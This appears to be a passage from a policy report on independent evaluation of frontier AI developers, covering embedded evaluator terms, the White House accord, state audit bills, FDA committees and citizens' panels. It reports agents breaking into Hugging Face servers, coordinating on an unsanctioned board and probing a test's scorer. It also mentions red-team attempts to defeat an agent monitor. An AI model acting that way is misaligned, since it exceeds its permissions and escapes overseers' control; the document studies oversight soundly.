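The value of a checker's report depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the checker, and on what the checker may see and publish. METR's early work with developers fell short on several of these points. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to influence a release.

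In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised a much stronger arrangement: embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. The terms vary considerably between evaluators.

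| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | More limited than METR's | A handful of models and selected internal records, for six weeks |
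| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | More limited rights than METR's | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

METR has the best terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six of its staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. To prevent leaks, the six may not share their work even with METR researchers working on other Anthropic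 projects.

The companies seem to have resisted such terms at first. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. That was about three weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised publication "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

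Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the findings, since the examiner works for an agency with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could decline to work with it again. METR's funding gives it some protection. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need a developer's fee, but it does need access and computing credits, which developers supply.

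Faculty's position is weaker. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the manager responsible for that client may be more worried about losing it.

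#### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

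Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's controls. They can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, although they can ask for others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions.

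OpenAI has a reasonable case for the rule, because an informal remark may be wrong. It may also ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential to the agreement.

A more serious restriction is that Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but cannot publish anything about the results. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the worst problem turns up in an unreleased model, the public will depend on that committee to act. Transluce will, however, publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so readers will know about some of the gaps. It also hopes to return for a fuller assessment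 in early 2027, but the details are not final, so OpenAI could respond to a harsh report by offering worse terms or refusing a second assessment.

Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work hardly counts as checking on the public's behalf. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, though he welcomes the four agreements as a voluntary step by OpenAI with credible partners.

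### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Outside investigators can make findings public even when their access is brief. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher examined what the models had done, and METR published their findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

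These facts matter to anyone deciding how far to trust a group of agents, and they came from people OpenAI did not employ. But the investigators at first had only two days on site and later got four more, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators disclosed this weakness themselves, and Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, used it to argue that the study was incomplete.

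METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had published its own report on the same day as METR's, so it is hard to know how much METR's added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the senators did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

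### The White House accord and state audit laws

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of oversight that a company should have under the accord: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method.

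Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the auditor's report goes to the company's board. The accord is about a page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and none of the four layers includes a public report.

CNA reports that the companies and the White House set deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. That could be useful if they help improve the standards, but a company might also write standards it already knows its auditor will say it meets.

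State legislation could turn some of these promises into duties. Illinois' SB 315 concerns mandatory outside audits of large frontier developers. A legal requirement would stop developers from cancelling audits, but a developer that still chose and paid its auditor could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify that developers had adequately reduced their models' risks. A certified developer would get a partial defence if somebody sued over harm from its model, which would give companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification. The attorney general could withdraw a poor certifier's licence, but developers could shop around among certifiers. American mortgage lenders could similarly choose their regulator before the financial crisis, and Countrywide moved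 to one that relied on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress later abolished that regulator. A certifier's mistake might also make it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would regulate auditors. They would have to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and the public could report misconduct. This would make dishonest auditors easier to identify, but the bill would not require developers to hire an auditor.

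### Comfort without control

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power warned that audits can reassure people without giving anyone more control. He was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they check an organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors want. Some keep this paperwork separate from their actual work, while others start to do whatever is easiest to audit. When a scandal reveals that an audit failed, the usual response is to add more audits.

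The White House accord fits this description closely. A team checks the controls, an auditor checks whether the controls work, and a committee reads the reports. All three could do their jobs well without anyone considering whether the company should release the model, though a customer who hears that the model is "independently audited" may assume someone did.

One reply to Power is that auditors can test controls by attacking them instead of reading about them, which can find weaknesses that better records would not reveal. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

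The rules for appointing and paying auditors can change what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

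A smokestack reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's alignment, so the effect on AI audits might be smaller. But the experiment is good evidence for Anthropic's view that pooled funding would be better than its own. It also suggests that a fund should come with random assignment and rechecks, since the researchers changed all of these together and cannot attribute the result to the funding alone.

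### The FDA's advisory committees

Even with a good auditor, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long let outsiders take part in that decision. When it is unsure about a drug, it can consult a committee of outside specialists, which often includes a representative of consumers or patients. Before the meeting, the FDA and the drug's maker publish their papers, except for trade secrets. Members of the public can speak for a few minutes each. The committee then votes on specific questions, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and the record shows how each member voted.

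The votes of FDA advisory committees are not binding. Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) studied the human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA approved 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote and refused 67% after an unfavourable one. The agency was therefore much more likely to overrule an unfavourable vote than a favourable one.

When an agency's advisers vote in public, outsiders can see whether the agency overrules them. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered whether a trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was good evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The vote was not binding, and the FDA approved the drug the following June. Three members resigned, and Congress investigated. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, outsiders had no comparable record of any disagreement among the people who advised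 on the release.

The FDA can often choose whether to consult these committees, so it can stop when it finds them inconvenient, and it has relied on them less in recent years. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the agency's chief drug regulator, said he wanted to move away from panels that vote on individual drugs, partly because the meetings took so much work. The agency had also begun publishing the letters that tell companies why it will not approve a drug. These letters are useful, but they explain a decision after it is made, while a committee meeting gives people a chance to influence it. The FDA also held discussions that year with experts it had picked itself, outside the usual committee procedure.

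A similar hearing could work for the few AI models near the most serious thresholds. The committee might include a hospital's head of security, a virologist and a consumer representative. It would read a version of the test results without hazardous details, while a few members with security clearance read the rest. It could then vote on whether the safeguards justify a general release. The developer could still release the model after losing the vote, but would have to explain why.

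### Citizens' panels on AI

Committee members are mostly specialists, and members of the public who speak at hearings often have a strong interest in the result. Some are patients whose travel the drug's maker has paid for. A citizens' panel tries to avoid both problems. The organisers select ordinary people, usually by lottery, to form a group that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, question them, discuss the issue for several days and make recommendations.

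In 2019, two British citizens' juries considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if this made it less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, none with a technical background, and met for five days. They looked at stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in the medical cases but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had helped to commission the juries and used their findings in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions.

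The People's Panel on AI had less influence. Connected by Data, a campaign group, brought together 11 people, chosen by lottery, for events around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI and a bigger role for citizens in British AI policy. The British government had not commissioned the panel, so it had no obligation to adopt the recommendations or reply to them.

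Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a larger and quicker method in 2023. They asked about 1,000 Americans online to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. The participants did not meet or hear from experts, so this was closer to an interactive survey than a panel. Anthropic turned the most popular statements into a set of principles and trained a small experimental model on them. It later added one of these principles, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to the rules for its commercial Claude 3 models. The public had some effect on a real product, but Anthropic decided which idea to adopt.

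None of the three groups set a threshold for releasing a model. A panel could reasonably discuss one if the question was about the level of risk rather than the pass mark. For example, members could consider whether a company should release a model that gives amateur hackers substantial help if it also helps hospitals find flaws in their systems.

### Cost, delay, capture and tokenism

Panels are cheap compared with testing. Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000, less than 1% of AISI's annual budget. Hearings cost more than the amount budgeted for them, because the developer's specialists have to prepare. An expensive hearing is easier to justify for a model with "Critical" abilities than for a routine update.

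Delay is a stronger objection. Developers release new models every few weeks, and a panel may take months to recruit and meet. If a model is useful for repairing software, waiting also leaves people exposed to attacks it could have prevented. A panel therefore suits questions that apply to many releases, such as how much help to attackers is tolerable, and it could revisit its answer each year. A hearing about one model could take place in the weeks when outside evaluators are testing it, if the committee already exists.

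Capture can affect panels as well as auditors. If a lottery picks a panel's members, lobbyists cannot cultivate them years in advance, but whoever writes the briefing and invites the experts can still steer them. A panel that hears only about stopped cancer research will probably choose a different threshold from one that hears only about stolen hospital records. Publishing the briefing and letting both developers and their critics choose witnesses would help, although the organisers would still decide which question to ask.

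Tokenism may be the hardest problem to solve. In a 1969 article, the American planner Sherry Arnstein counted informing and consulting people as tokenism when they have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. French President Emmanuel Macron promised a citizens' climate convention that he would pass on its proposals "without filter", but its 150 members later gave his government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. An official who only wants to look open could hold a panel and ignore it. A legal duty to answer every recommendation in writing, within perhaps 60 days, would at least make that visible.

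If a panel had the final word, other citizens would have to defer to it blindly. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that this would give them no more control than deferring to experts. The 60 people on a panel may have changed their minds after hearing the evidence, but everyone else has not heard it. A panel that advises an elected legislature avoids much of this objection, because voters can remove legislators for following or ignoring its advice. People in other countries cannot vote those legislators out, so a British or American panel would need some way to hear from them before recommending a level of risk they would also bear.
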